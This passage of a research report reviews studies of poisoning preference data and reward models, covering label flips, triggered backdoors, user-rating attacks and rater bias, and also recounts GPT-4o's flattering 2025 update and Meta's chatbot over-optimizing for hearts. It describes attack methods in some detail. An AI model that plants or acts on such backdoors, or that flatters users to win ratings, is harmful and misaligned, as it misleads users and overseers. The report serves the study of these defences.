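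where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poisoning share. With natural logarithms, this gives a mention rate of 0.06% when there is no poison. A poisoning share of 0.1% raises it only to 0.07%, and 1% raises it to 0.25%. The rate reaches 4.5% at a share of 3% and about 79% at 5%. Small amounts do very little on this curve, and most of the change comes near the end.

The formula is only a rough guide. For Qwen-1.5-14B, it predicts that about 6% of answers will mention Tesla when 3% of the data is poisoned, but in the main test the rate rose by 65 percentage points. Still, a sudden rise after a long flat stretch would make an attack hard to spot early, as in the ten-rating example.

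### Newer experiments

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024), which later appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Wu, Wang and colleagues studied attackers who flip labels to raise or lower a reward model's scores for particular outcomes. They tested the attacks on a LLaMA-7B reward model for safety, on simulated robots and video games, and on a recommendation dataset. In the safety test, flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough for a success rate of nearly 100%. Many of the other tests required flipping 1% to 10%, and the best method of choosing which labels to flip varied by domain.

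Wu and colleagues' 0.3% is lower than Rando and Tramèr's 0.5%, and their attack used no trigger, but the two attacks had different goals. Wu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reward model ranked chosen targets above or below other outcomes, while Rando and Tramèr wanted the reward model to reverse its judgment on every harmful prompt. Promoting a few targets resembles the concentrated voting that let a small coalition win one topic. Wu and colleagues also report a significant effect on policies trained with the poisoned reward model.

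A model can learn a poisoned preference but usually not act on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes training a Pythia model and a Qwen model with DPO on Anthropic data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. After training, each model assigned the poisoned answer a higher probability than the alternative in about 99% of pairs, up from less than 7% before. Yet the attack succeeded in only 30% of tests on Pythia and 7% on Qwen. Both models still improved on an ordinary benchmark.

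All of this work involves one attacker. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, studied the effect of poisoning both supervised fine-tuning and the preference training that follows it. They used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuning data included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests, and poisoning 2% of these, or 90 examples, was enough to make the models comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training, with either DPO or PPO, then brought this rate close to zero, so the backdoor appeared to be gone.

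The poisoned behavior came back when Sanderson and colleagues also poisoned the preference data. With DPO on the smallest model, flipping 1.5% of the preference pairs produced a 92.8% success rate without any earlier poison. Flipping 1% and also poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples produced 100%. The researchers treat these as equal amounts of poison, but the percentages refer to datasets of very different sizes. The combined attack was more effective even though it altered fewer records, about 450 compared with roughly 640. With PPO, poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, even when they flipped 5% of the reward model's pairs. Poisoning both stages worked on every model except the smallest.

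Both backdoors can survive even if the attackers don't know about each other. When Sanderson and colleagues gave the two stages different triggers, each trigger shifted the DPO-trained model's answers, and the later one dominated when a prompt contained both. The effects were much weaker with PPO. The strongest version of this attack also requires access to the fine-tuning data, which a rater who only compares answers doesn't have.

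| Study | Models and data | Poisoning share | Target | Result | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, PPO; 330,000 safety pairs | 5%, selected flips | Longer answers | 63 to 86 tokens on average | Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% |
| Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, PPO; Anthropic safety pairs | 0.5% for the reward model, 5% for the policy; random flips | Harmful answers after a trigger | 7B reward model's accuracy fell from 73% to 42.5% at 0.5%; policy backdoor at 5% | Preserved without the trigger |
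| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 XXL, three rounds of best-of-32; forum and Anthropic pairs | 1% and 4.6%, added pairs | Mentions of a company or group | 18 of 24 attacks succeeded | Reward-model accuracy stayed near 72% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma 7B, DPO; Anthropic safety pairs | 0.5% selected or 4–5% random with a trigger; 25% selected without | Harmful answers | Marked increase in harmfulness | Prompts without the trigger were the comparison for backdoors |
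| Fu and colleagues | 22 models, DPO; Anthropic pairs and UltraFeedback | 3% edited; 5% flipped | Mentions of an entity; worse answers in one respect | Mentions rose by 0.7 to 82 points; average quality drop of 13 to 33 points | Usually within 2 points without the trigger |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B reward model (safety test) | 0.3%, selected flips | Higher or lower scores for chosen targets | Nearly 100% success | Tracked through overall test accuracy |
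| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Pythia and Qwen, DPO; Anthropic pairs | 10% | A backdoor | 30% and 7% success | Still improved on a benchmark |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 1.7B to 8B, DPO and PPO; Anthropic safety pairs | 1% of pairs plus 0.5% of refusal examples (DPO, Qwen3 1.7B) | Harmful answers after a trigger | 100% success | Almost no harmful compliance without the trigger after fine-tuning |

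The shares in the table don't form a ranking of which method is safest, because the studies counted different things as success.

### How much does choosing the flips help?

Wang and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, flipping 5% of the labels either selectively or at random. Selected flips raised the average answer length to 86 tokens, and random flips raised it to 74. Random flips did more damage to safety, with 13.7% of answers harmful compared with 9.9% for selected flips. On the Anthropic dataset, selected flips added about 13 tokens, while random flips didn't lengthen answers. Even the random flips favored longer answers, since they were drawn only from pairs where the longer answer had lost.

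Pathmanathan and colleagues report a larger advantage for selected flips, with 0.5% having as much effect as 4–5% at random. That result depends on the measure and on how long the model trains. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the Llama 2 model's answers at 3.42 out of 5 with 0.5% of selected flips, compared with 3.43 for 4% of random flips and 2.93 for 5%. On scores from a separate reward model, however, the selected flips had a smaller effect (2.46) than the random ones (3.02 and 4.26). After only two passes, GPT-4 also rated the selected attack below both random ones. It is therefore uncertain whether selection reduces the number of flips needed tenfold, but at equal shares of 0.5% and above, selected flips had a larger effect than random ones on both measures.

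With DPO, a flipped label affects training most when the policy is confident in the honest answer, so Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped the labels on pairs where a cleanly trained model was most confident. The pairs chosen this way varied between models. Mistral and Gemma shared about 22% of their top 0.5% of pairs, while Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who chooses pairs using an open model unlike the target may therefore lose much of the benefit.

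Rando and Tramèr found much less benefit from selection. They poisoned the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness, and at a share of 0.5% this attack was slightly less effective than random selection, leaving the reward model with 49% accuracy instead of 42.5%. At 3% it was more effective, and at 5% there was no real difference. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two separate learning steps in PPO-based training make it harder to exploit a few influential pairs. The selected pairs may also not have been the most influential ones.

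Choosing more carefully which labels to flip may lower the numbers in the table. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* presents a procedure that can reduce the number of flips in any existing set while keeping the same effect. The reduction is largest when the reward model uses few features relative to the size of the dataset.

### Why a corrupted reward model may leave the policy unchanged

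In Rando and Tramèr's main runs, corrupting the policy took ten times as much poisoned data as corrupting the reward model, partly because a reward model can only score the answers it is given. If the policy never writes a harmful answer during PPO, it is never rewarded for one, even if the reward model would have scored it highly. The attacker chose some of the prompts but can't write or label the policy's answers at this stage. Poisoning more prompts helps because it gives the policy more chances to produce an answer that the reward model scores highly. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy also makes the policy harder to corrupt.

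Results from Baumgärtner and colleagues fit this explanation. Their attack succeeded whenever the fine-tuned model already mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its samples. With one exception, it failed when the reward model preferred the poisoned answer in fewer than 82.8% of comparisons with a good ordinary one. These cut-offs come from 24 attacks on one model and shouldn't be treated as general limits. They suggest that an attacker needs both a fine-tuned model that sometimes produces the poisoned answer and a reward model that prefers it.

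Sanderson and colleagues supplied those two ingredients separately. The poisoned fine-tuning data taught the model to produce harmful answers after the trigger, and the poisoned reward model rewarded it for continuing to do so. This is probably why the two worked together with PPO but neither worked alone. A company that tested each dataset separately could have concluded that both were harmless.

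Rando and Tramèr's policy became vulnerable at 5% poisoning, but poisoning the reward model alone failed at the same share in Sanderson and colleagues' experiments. Rando and Tramèr also used the poisoned conversations in supervised fine-tuning, which might explain the difference, but they report that their attack also works with clean fine-tuning data. The models and training settings also differed, and nobody has run the two set-ups side by side.

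*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* reports a similar gap with DPO, even though DPO has no separate reward model, and suggests a possible cause. DPO rewards making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, even if the preferred answer remains unlikely. Suppose the poisoned answer starts with a probability of one in a million and its rival with one in a thousand. Training could reverse their order by pushing the rival down to one in a billion. The model would then prefer the poisoned answer a thousand to one but still almost never write it.

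### Are larger models safer?

Several of the studies varied model size, and none found that larger models were reliably safer. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Baumgärtner and colleagues tried a smaller reward model, which didn't prevent the attack either.

In the entity tests by Fu and colleagues, larger models were sometimes more susceptible and sometimes less. Within the Qwen-2.5 family, the average rise in mentions was 8 points for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 31 for 7 billion, 78 for 14 billion and 54 for 32 billion. In the Llama-2 family, the rise was 67 points at 7 billion parameters but only 12 at 13 billion, and mentions barely changed in either Yi-1.5 model. When the attack targeted answer quality, the average drop for Qwen-2.5 grew with each increase in model size, from 16 points in the smallest model to 33 in the largest.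 Among the Qwen3 models that Sanderson and colleagues trained with PPO, only the smallest resisted the combined attack.

A larger model may learn to link a rare phrase to a behaviour more easily, which would help an attacker. The data don't show whether this happens, because the choice of trigger can matter more than the choice of model. Fu and colleagues tried eight triggers on Llama-3-8B, with the same target and the same 3% share of poisoned data, and the rise in mentions of the target ranged from 5 to 97 points. A model that resisted one trigger could therefore easily fail against another.

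### Training on answers that a program can check

Some reinforcement learning uses automatic checks instead of preferences. A program can compare a model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or run the model's code against a set of tests. Sanderson and colleagues discuss one such method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to the same prompt, a rule scores each one, and training favours those that scored better than the rest of the group. This setup has no preference labels to flip and no reward model for false ratings to corrupt.

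This removes one method of attack, but someone could still change what training rewards by altering the answer key or the tests. Sanderson and colleagues also cite an attack on a decentralized version of GRPO, in which untrusted computers generate some of the answers. They left that case out of their own work because they assume the company controls its training computers.

Human preferences remain useful wherever no program can decide what counts as a good answer, such as how warm a reply should be or which of two decent products to recommend. Meta's hearts are an example. Cursor also trains on its users' reactions, even though tests can check much of the work in programming. The same model can be trained on both automatic checks and human preferences, so checking its mathematics automatically doesn't protect its product recommendations from poisoned ratings.

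### Could an outsider control enough data?

In the Anthropic dataset that several of these studies used, 0.5% is 212 pairs and 5% is about 2,100. A rater who judged 200 pairs a day could label 212 pairs in just over a day and 2,100 in about eleven days. For the 330,000 pairs in the Wang and colleagues experiment, 5% would take the same rater more than 80 days, so an attacker would probably need a group. Wu and colleagues list several ways to get one, including signing up on crowdwork sites, bribing existing annotators and creating fake accounts, but note that each costs money or reaches only a limited number of raters.

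Attacks that select which pairs to poison are harder than the small number of pairs suggests. Pathmanathan and colleagues searched the entire dataset for the most influential 0.5%, which came to 212 pairs. If a company assigns pairs at random, a coalition that judges 5% of them will receive only about 11 of those 212, though it can still pick the most influential pairs among those it receives. Choosing from the whole dataset requires access to the stored file, and usually a model similar to the one under attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes access to the whole dataset, but they showed that the attacker does not need the company's clean reward model, since a public classifier for harmful content worked about as well.

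Attacks that use triggers are also difficult because someone has to put the trigger into the prompts. Rando and Tramèr assume the attacker is an annotator who writes the prompt and then judges the answers, as Anthropic's annotators did when they made the dataset. Wang and colleagues object that annotators can typically only rank answers, and that an odd word would be easy to find. An annotator who doesn't control the prompts can only use attacks like the 25% one, which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical, or pursue narrower goals such as longer answers. Chatbot users write their own prompts, and *LLM Hypnosis* tested what they can achieve with ratings alone.

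A data supplier can poison preference data much more easily than any rater can. Baumgärtner and colleagues point out that developers often train on public preference datasets to save money. Someone who publishes or maintains such a dataset can add a few thousand pairs without working through a rating queue, and could match most of the poisoned shares in the table. These experiments are therefore fairly realistic tests of a compromised dataset, but less realistic tests of dishonest raters.

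### Do small open models stand in for current ones?

None of these studies attacked a leading commercial model. The largest model in the table has 32 billion parameters, and the largest policy trained with a poisoned reward model has 13 billion. Wang and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test anything bigger. Results within model families show no consistent trend with size, so they can't be reliably extended to much larger models, and there is no reason to assume that size alone protects those models.

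The training process also differs, because most of the experiments reuse Anthropic's 2022 dataset, whose answers came from other models. Rando and Tramèr warn that an attack might behave differently if people kept rating the new model's own answers as it trained. Honest raters could then mark down any harmful answers they saw. If those answers appeared only with a secret trigger, honest raters wouldn't see them, and a coalition could keep rewarding the behaviour in each new round.

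Companies also combine several scores, as Meta did for its chatbot. A sound safety score should work against an attack that makes answers harmful, but it would do little against one that makes answers longer or makes a chatbot praise a particular brand, because such answers can be safe. The results for the less alarming targets in these experiments may therefore carry over to deployed systems better than the results for the harmful ones, although the exact shares almost certainly won't.

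## Can ordinary users poison a model through ratings alone?

Someone who only rates a chatbot's answers can't flip other people's labels or add answers they wrote, so they have much less control than the attackers in most of the preceding experiments. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues give this limited control as one of three reasons why user ratings seemed safe to train on. The other two were that many honest ratings would outweigh a few false ones, and that preference training changes a model's tone and style but not its knowledge.

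### An earlier attack that used only prompts

*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that works through users' prompts, without false ratings. It targets systems where users supply the prompts, the policy answers them, and an existing reward model scores the answers. The attacker looks for prompts that contain a chosen word, such as a politician's name, and that produce toxic answers which the reward model still scores highly. Training then rewards the policy for toxic answers when that word appears.

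With 1% of the prompts poisoned, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model averaged a toxicity score of 0.254 when the trigger name appeared and 0.078 when it didn't. The original model scored below 0.08 in both cases. Poisoning more prompts didn't increase the effect. The score with the name was 0.179 with 5% poisoned and 0.217 with 50%. Results on smaller models were also uneven, and one poisoned model was less toxic after the trigger than a model trained on clean prompts. The experiments show that the attack can work, but 1% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of prompts an attacker must poison.

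Chen and colleagues estimate that 2 to 10 malicious users could supply that 1%. They assume a dataset of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts and about 38 prompts per user, the average in the data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. By those figures, 1% of the prompts would take only 2 to 6 users, but a dataset of millions of prompts would need far more. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that a stronger model may refuse many of the prompts, and that the attack depends on the reward model failing to detect toxic answers.

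### How a user gets a false answer to rate

Hilel and colleagues also let the user rate answers with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Suppose the user wants a model to believe in an invented animal. If they ask about the animal, the model will probably say that it doesn't exist, and there will be no false answer to reward. So the user writes a prompt that contains a false statement and a true one, and tells the model to pick one at random. The user then gives a thumbs-up to the false statement whenever it appears and a thumbs-down to the true one. The model still produces the answer, but the user wrote most of its text, so the rule that users can't write the answers they rate gives less protection than it seems to.

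The random choice matters because training can't reward an answer that never appears, and can't make an answer more probable if it is already certain. A simplified calculation shows how the two limits combine. Let p be the probability that the model gives the false answer, with the sound answer as the only alternative. At the start of training, a thumbs-up on the false answer pushes the model towards it with a strength proportional to 1 − p. The user gets to give that thumbs-up in only a share p of their attempts, so the average push per attempt is proportional to

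p(1 − p)

The average effect is largest when p is one half. When p is 1% or 99%, it is about a twenty-fifth as large. A thumbs-down on the sound answer pushes in the same direction, and its average effect follows the same formula.

Models generally comply with such prompts. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47%, and Zephyr-7B 68%, although Zephyr sometimes added other text. Hilel and colleagues didn't train GPT-5 on the ratings, so its result shows only that a much stronger model will also produce the answers the attack needs.

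The user hopes the change will carry over to the model's answers when other people ask an ordinary question about the animal. This can happen because the same network answers both prompts. In a second version of the attack, the user adds the ordinary question to the end of the prompt, which makes the two contexts more alike.

### What the ratings changed

For the main experiment, Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 examples. Of these, 200 simulated the attacker's ratings, and the rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers to general requests. They then asked the model to choose between a false statement about the animal and a correct one. Before training, it chose the false one 5% of the time. The basic attack raised this to 51%, and adding the ordinary question raised it to 65%. When they edited the training data directly, pairing the plain question with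 the false answer, the model chose the false statement 97% of the time.

These are large changes, but a model that picked at random between two answers would choose the false one 50% of the time. The basic attack therefore removed the model's preference for the truth without giving it a clear preference for the falsehood. The stronger version produced a modest preference for the falsehood. In this test, the same invented statements could appear in both the training data and the questions, so the model may sometimes have chosen wording it had already seen.

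The attack also worked with fake financial news, such as a sudden stock market crash. Without poisoned ratings, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time, perhaps because a small model can't easily tell whether a plausible news item is true. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, it did so 80.7% of the time. Hilel and colleagues also tried other mixtures, with up to 1,000 poisoned and 10,000 ordinary examples. With 100 poisoned and 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time.

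In a third test, the attacker rewarded code that connects to a website without checking its security certificate, which would let someone intercept the traffic. After training on data that was again 10% poisoned, the model chose the insecure code 53% of the time.

The attacks had little effect on general ability. Scores on TinyMMLU, a 100-question test of general knowledge, stayed around 60% after the invented-animal attacks and rose two points after the fake-news attack. A test this short could miss a small decline, but a company that relied on general tests would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

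### Choosing a falsehood and writing one

People who use a chatbot don't usually give it two answers to choose from. In the version of their study that they presented at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Hilel and colleagues added tests in which the model had to answer in its own words. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained the attacker's claim or showed its influence.

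The insecure code appeared in 60% of the model's solutions, but the invented animal and the fake news rarely appeared. Hilel and colleagues poisoned 10% to 40% of the examples in datasets of 1,000 to 5,000, and the model kept giving its original answers. When they poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, 16% of its answers were false. On their workshop poster, they give figures of 11% for the invented animal and 8% for fake news, also with a large amount of training data.

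| Target and method | Poisoned examples | Poisoned answer chosen from those offered | Poisoned answer in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, ratings only, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51% or 65% (5% before) | Almost never |
| Fake news, ratings only, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7% (34% without poison) | Almost never |
| Insecure code, ratings only, KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal, ratings only, DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% | 5% |
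| Direct editing of the data | 200 of 2,000 | 97% | 93% |

The last row helps explain the failures. Direct editing made the model state the falsehood in 93% of its own answers, so 200 examples were enough to teach it a false fact. The user's ratings had much less effect because the model learned from them in an unusual context, where the prompt offered both statements. It may have learned mainly which statement to pick when given both. The two-answer test is closer to that context than an ordinary question is, so it probably overstates how far the change spread.

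The training settings differed too. To keep the model from breaking down in the open-ended tests, Hilel and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to a fifth of its earlier value and went through the data three times instead of once. Some of the gap between the two kinds of test could come from these changes rather than the questions.

The DPO-trained models in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* likewise learned to prefer a poisoned answer but usually didn't write it.

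Insecure code may be easier to plant because the model can already write it. Hilel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily make an existing behavior more common than replace something the model has learned with a new claim. If so, the most likely targets are choices between things a model already does, such as which software library it recommends, rather than invented facts.

Hilel and colleagues describe the DPO results as comparable to those with KTO, but their numbers don't support this. The model chose the falsehood 11% of the time with DPO, compared with 51% or 65% with KTO. Their wording could also mean a rise of 11 percentage points, which would still be a far smaller effect. The experiment shows that the attack isn't limited to KTO, but it was weak with DPO.

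### Is one user enough?

Hilel and colleagues write in the abstract of the workshop version that "a single unprivileged user" can cause lasting changes throughout a system. At one rating a minute, one person could give 200 ratings in less than three and a half hours.

It is much less certain that those ratings would reach the training data. In the experiment, every poisoned rating did. A company that receives 100 million ratings and trains on a random million of them would keep, on average, two of the attacker's 200. To get 200 into the dataset, the attacker would have to give about 20,000. A company may also remove repeated prompts, limit the number of ratings per account, or discard conversations in which the user dictated the answer. Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

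It is also unclear how the model's size affects the attack. Zephyr-7B is small and dates from 2023. A current commercial model's knowledge of well-established facts may be harder to change, but the model may also follow the attacker's instructions more reliably and learn more from each example. In the experiments with direct access to the data, a model's size had no consistent relationship to its resistance, so there is little basis for predicting which effect would be larger.

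Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment independently, on a larger model or with ratings from a live service. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on hidden backdoors and loyalties in AI systems, warns that attackers could draw out subtly biased answers and give them a thumbs-up, but it presents this as a possibility, not a test result. *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) examines a related danger, poisoned feedback in systems that store lessons as written text while the model's weights stay fixed, which doesn't involve the kind of training Hilel and colleagues studied.

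The experiments support a narrower claim than the abstract makes. One person's ratings can noticeably change a small model if the company trains on nearly all of them and mixes in no more than about 10,000 others. Whether the same person could affect a service with millions of raters depends largely on how that effect changes as honest feedback grows.

### The number of poisoned ratings or their share?

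Hilel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. They suggest that the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other things and so don't counteract them. The 73% result fits this explanation because it came from a mixture in which only about 1% of the examples were poisoned. But the sweep stopped at 10,000 ordinary examples and used the two-answer test.

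The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters comes from other kinds of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents planted to make them write gibberish in response to a trigger. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred weren't enough. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on example answers, some of which complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to how well the attack worked.

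*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found, by contrast, that doubling the number of poisoned examples had no effect when their share of the training data stayed at 40%. The researchers trained a model on short, ordinary-looking answers from another model that had been told to love Catholicism, after removing any visible references to it. The trained model became more likely to name Catholicism as its favourite religion. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean.

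Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, it answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They suggest that the clean lists helped the model connect the hidden trait with the name instead of the task. The attack needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, and in a dataset of 30,000 it worked best when 30% were poisoned. Clean data on unrelated tasks weakened the effect.

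These findings may differ because of whether the clean examples competed with the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues used a trigger that never appeared in the clean data, so no clean example taught the model to respond to it differently. Draganov and colleagues tried to change the model's general attitude without a trigger, and their clean examples may have pulled the model back towards its usual one. This explanation would also fit the voting calculation, in which only honest votes on the same question count against a coalition. It remains a conjecture, because none of these three studies trained on ratings.

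The length of training matters as well. If a company goes through its whole dataset once, the model trains on each poisoned rating once, however many honest ones there are. If the company instead trains for a fixed number of steps on a random sample, doubling the honest ratings roughly halves the number of poisoned ones in training. An attack that depends on that number would then depend on the poisoned share of all the ratings collected. Later training on clean data alone can also weaken an attack, as it slowly did with the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested.

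### What this would mean for a service with millions of raters

Suppose a company trains on ten million ratings. If 200 poisoned ratings are enough regardless of the total, one user could supply them in an afternoon, and they would make up 0.002% of the data. If the attacker needs 1% of the data, they must supply 100,000 ratings, or 200 from each of 500 accounts. If they need 10%, they must use 5,000 accounts at that rate. An organized group might manage either, but it would be much more likely to leave traces than one person.

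The answer probably varies by topic, since a large dataset protects common questions much better than rare ones. A company can reduce the number of poisoned ratings by training on a smaller random sample, but this leaves the attacker's share of the ratings on each topic unchanged on average. If the attacker supplied all the ratings on a topic, any ratings on that topic in the sample will still be the attacker's.

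## Can feedback bias a model when every rater is sincere?

The attacks described so far relied on false ratings, prompts written for the attack, or tampered data. Honest ratings can also mislead a model, because it learns only from the judgments that people happen to give and a company decides to collect.

Sincere raters can bias a model without coordinating if some are more likely to vote than others. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users prefer answer A to answer B, but those who prefer B are twice as likely to vote. A then gets only 43% of the votes. With β at 0.1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equal probability, training gives A a probability of about 5%, compared with 98% if everyone had voted.

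### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI reported that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the update. By Sunday the company had responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

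The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers this signal useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

This can happen even if the main signal doesn't change. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer a full point higher. If the thumbs signal has a tenth of the main signal's weight, the candid answer still scores 0.1 higher overall. If it has three tenths, the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher.

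OpenAI blamed the problem on its own training choices and reported no false or coordinated ratings. It is less certain how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and the same update changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly went well. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. But such comparisons count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so they were poorly suited to catching this fault. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well in them whether users find it useful or flattering.

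Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company hadn't told them to look for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and it had no pre-release test for it. It released the model because the numbers were favourable, despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then promised to block launches over behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the live comparisons looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, take hands-on testing more seriously, and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. It proposed an early testing phase for users who opt in, which might reveal problems sooner, although volunteers are not typical users.

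### What people react to

Meta's experience shows how sincere reactions can teach a model the wrong thing. The hearts that Han and colleagues used to train the Meta AI chatbot came disproportionately from certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship, recommendations and personal writing. People also often left a heart as they finished a chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one.

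The chatbot learned to say "goodbye" more often. The word appeared in 0.7% of messages before this training and in 2.8% after training with the heaviest weight on hearts. That version asked about half as many follow-up questions and sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. It earned 28% more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell 16%. A version with a third of the weight on hearts earned about 10% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell 4%.

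Users also seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, even when it is right to refuse. The model that predicted hearts therefore tended to give valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried using a simple safety filter to remove such examples from its training data, but this made little difference. The model was also bad at telling factual answers from false ones.

*CharacterFlywheel* describes similar problems with Meta's role-playing characters. People often gave no rating when a character asked a clarifying question, then gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model trained on the ratings favoured long answers over questions. Ratings at the end of a chat rewarded pleasantries. The balance of positive and negative ratings also varied between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could therefore predict ratings fairly well by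 recognizing the kind of conversation, without learning what made an answer good.

The ratings were still useful. In a small study by the same team, scores based on thumbs-up ratings agreed closely with scores based on annotators' preferences. The danger came from training too hard to raise an imperfect score. One version of the characters beat its predecessor in 71% of comparisons according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but in only 44% according to one trained on internal conversations. When Meta released that version, a measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%. The engineers now treat a large gap between the two win rates as a warning, and try to keep the new model's win rate below 65%.

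Ratings can misrepresent even user satisfaction, because people with strong reactions are the most likely to leave one. If 80% of users are satisfied but dissatisfied users are five times as likely to leave a rating, only 44% of the ratings will be positive. In simulations for *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), the plain average of the ratings differed from true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it relied on prior estimates of how often satisfied people leave ratings and how heavily negative ratings outnumber positive ones. A company would have to get those estimates from a source other than the ratings.

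Ignoring users would also be a mistake. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise their answers with and without access to users' feedback. The revisions that used the feedback fixed the problem in the original answer significantly more often, but AI judges comparing the revisions often preferred the one that had not fixed it. A company that relies on an AI judge to screen out bad feedback could therefore lose some of its most useful corrections.

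### What developers disclose

Meta has published the most detail about training on user reactions. Han and colleagues report weights of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and either 0.1 or 0.3 for heart reactions. When Meta selected conversations to train its characters, it capped each character at 3% of the total. It also sampled conversations to match either overall traffic or a chosen mix. These steps stop a popular character from dominating the data, but they don't control which users leave ratings.

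OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update omit the weight of the new signal, the number of ratings and any description of the raters. The company doesn't appear to have published anything as detailed on the subject since. Outsiders can learn that a company uses ratings, but usually not how much any group of users influences the result.

### Who rates

People who rate answers differ from those who don't. In a survey of ChatGPT users for *Constraining Participation* (2024), daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the rating features seemed to appeal more to people who already knew about AI. Most respondents were young men, consistent with other reports on ChatGPT's users. People who don't use the chatbot can't rate it, even if its answers affect them.

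Heavy users can easily supply most of the ratings. If a tenth of users each leave ten times as many ratings as each of the others, they supply 53% of the total. If these heavy users all prefer one style of answer and the other 90% all prefer another, the heavy users would narrowly win, without the extra accounts that a coalition might use.

Hiring annotators avoids some of this, but their backgrounds matter too. For *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 crowdworkers pairs of similar, often toxic comments about different groups, such as two religions, and asked whether a moderator should treat the two comments alike. The answers varied with age, politics and education, but not significantly with gender or race. The odds of accepting different treatment were 21% lower for people who stopped at high school than for people with at least a bachelor's degree. The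 researchers chose contentious pairs, so annotators' backgrounds may matter less in ordinary moderation decisions.

Lerner and colleagues then trained small language models on the judgments of one group at a time. The resulting models differed, but a group's own data didn't usually produce the best model of that group. For example, the model trained on people under 38 predicted older people's judgments with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 59.1% for the model trained on older people's own judgments and 50% for guessing. Differences in the amount of data from each group might explain such results. The models were trained on annotators' guesses about what the average American would say, because personal opinions were available for too few pairs.

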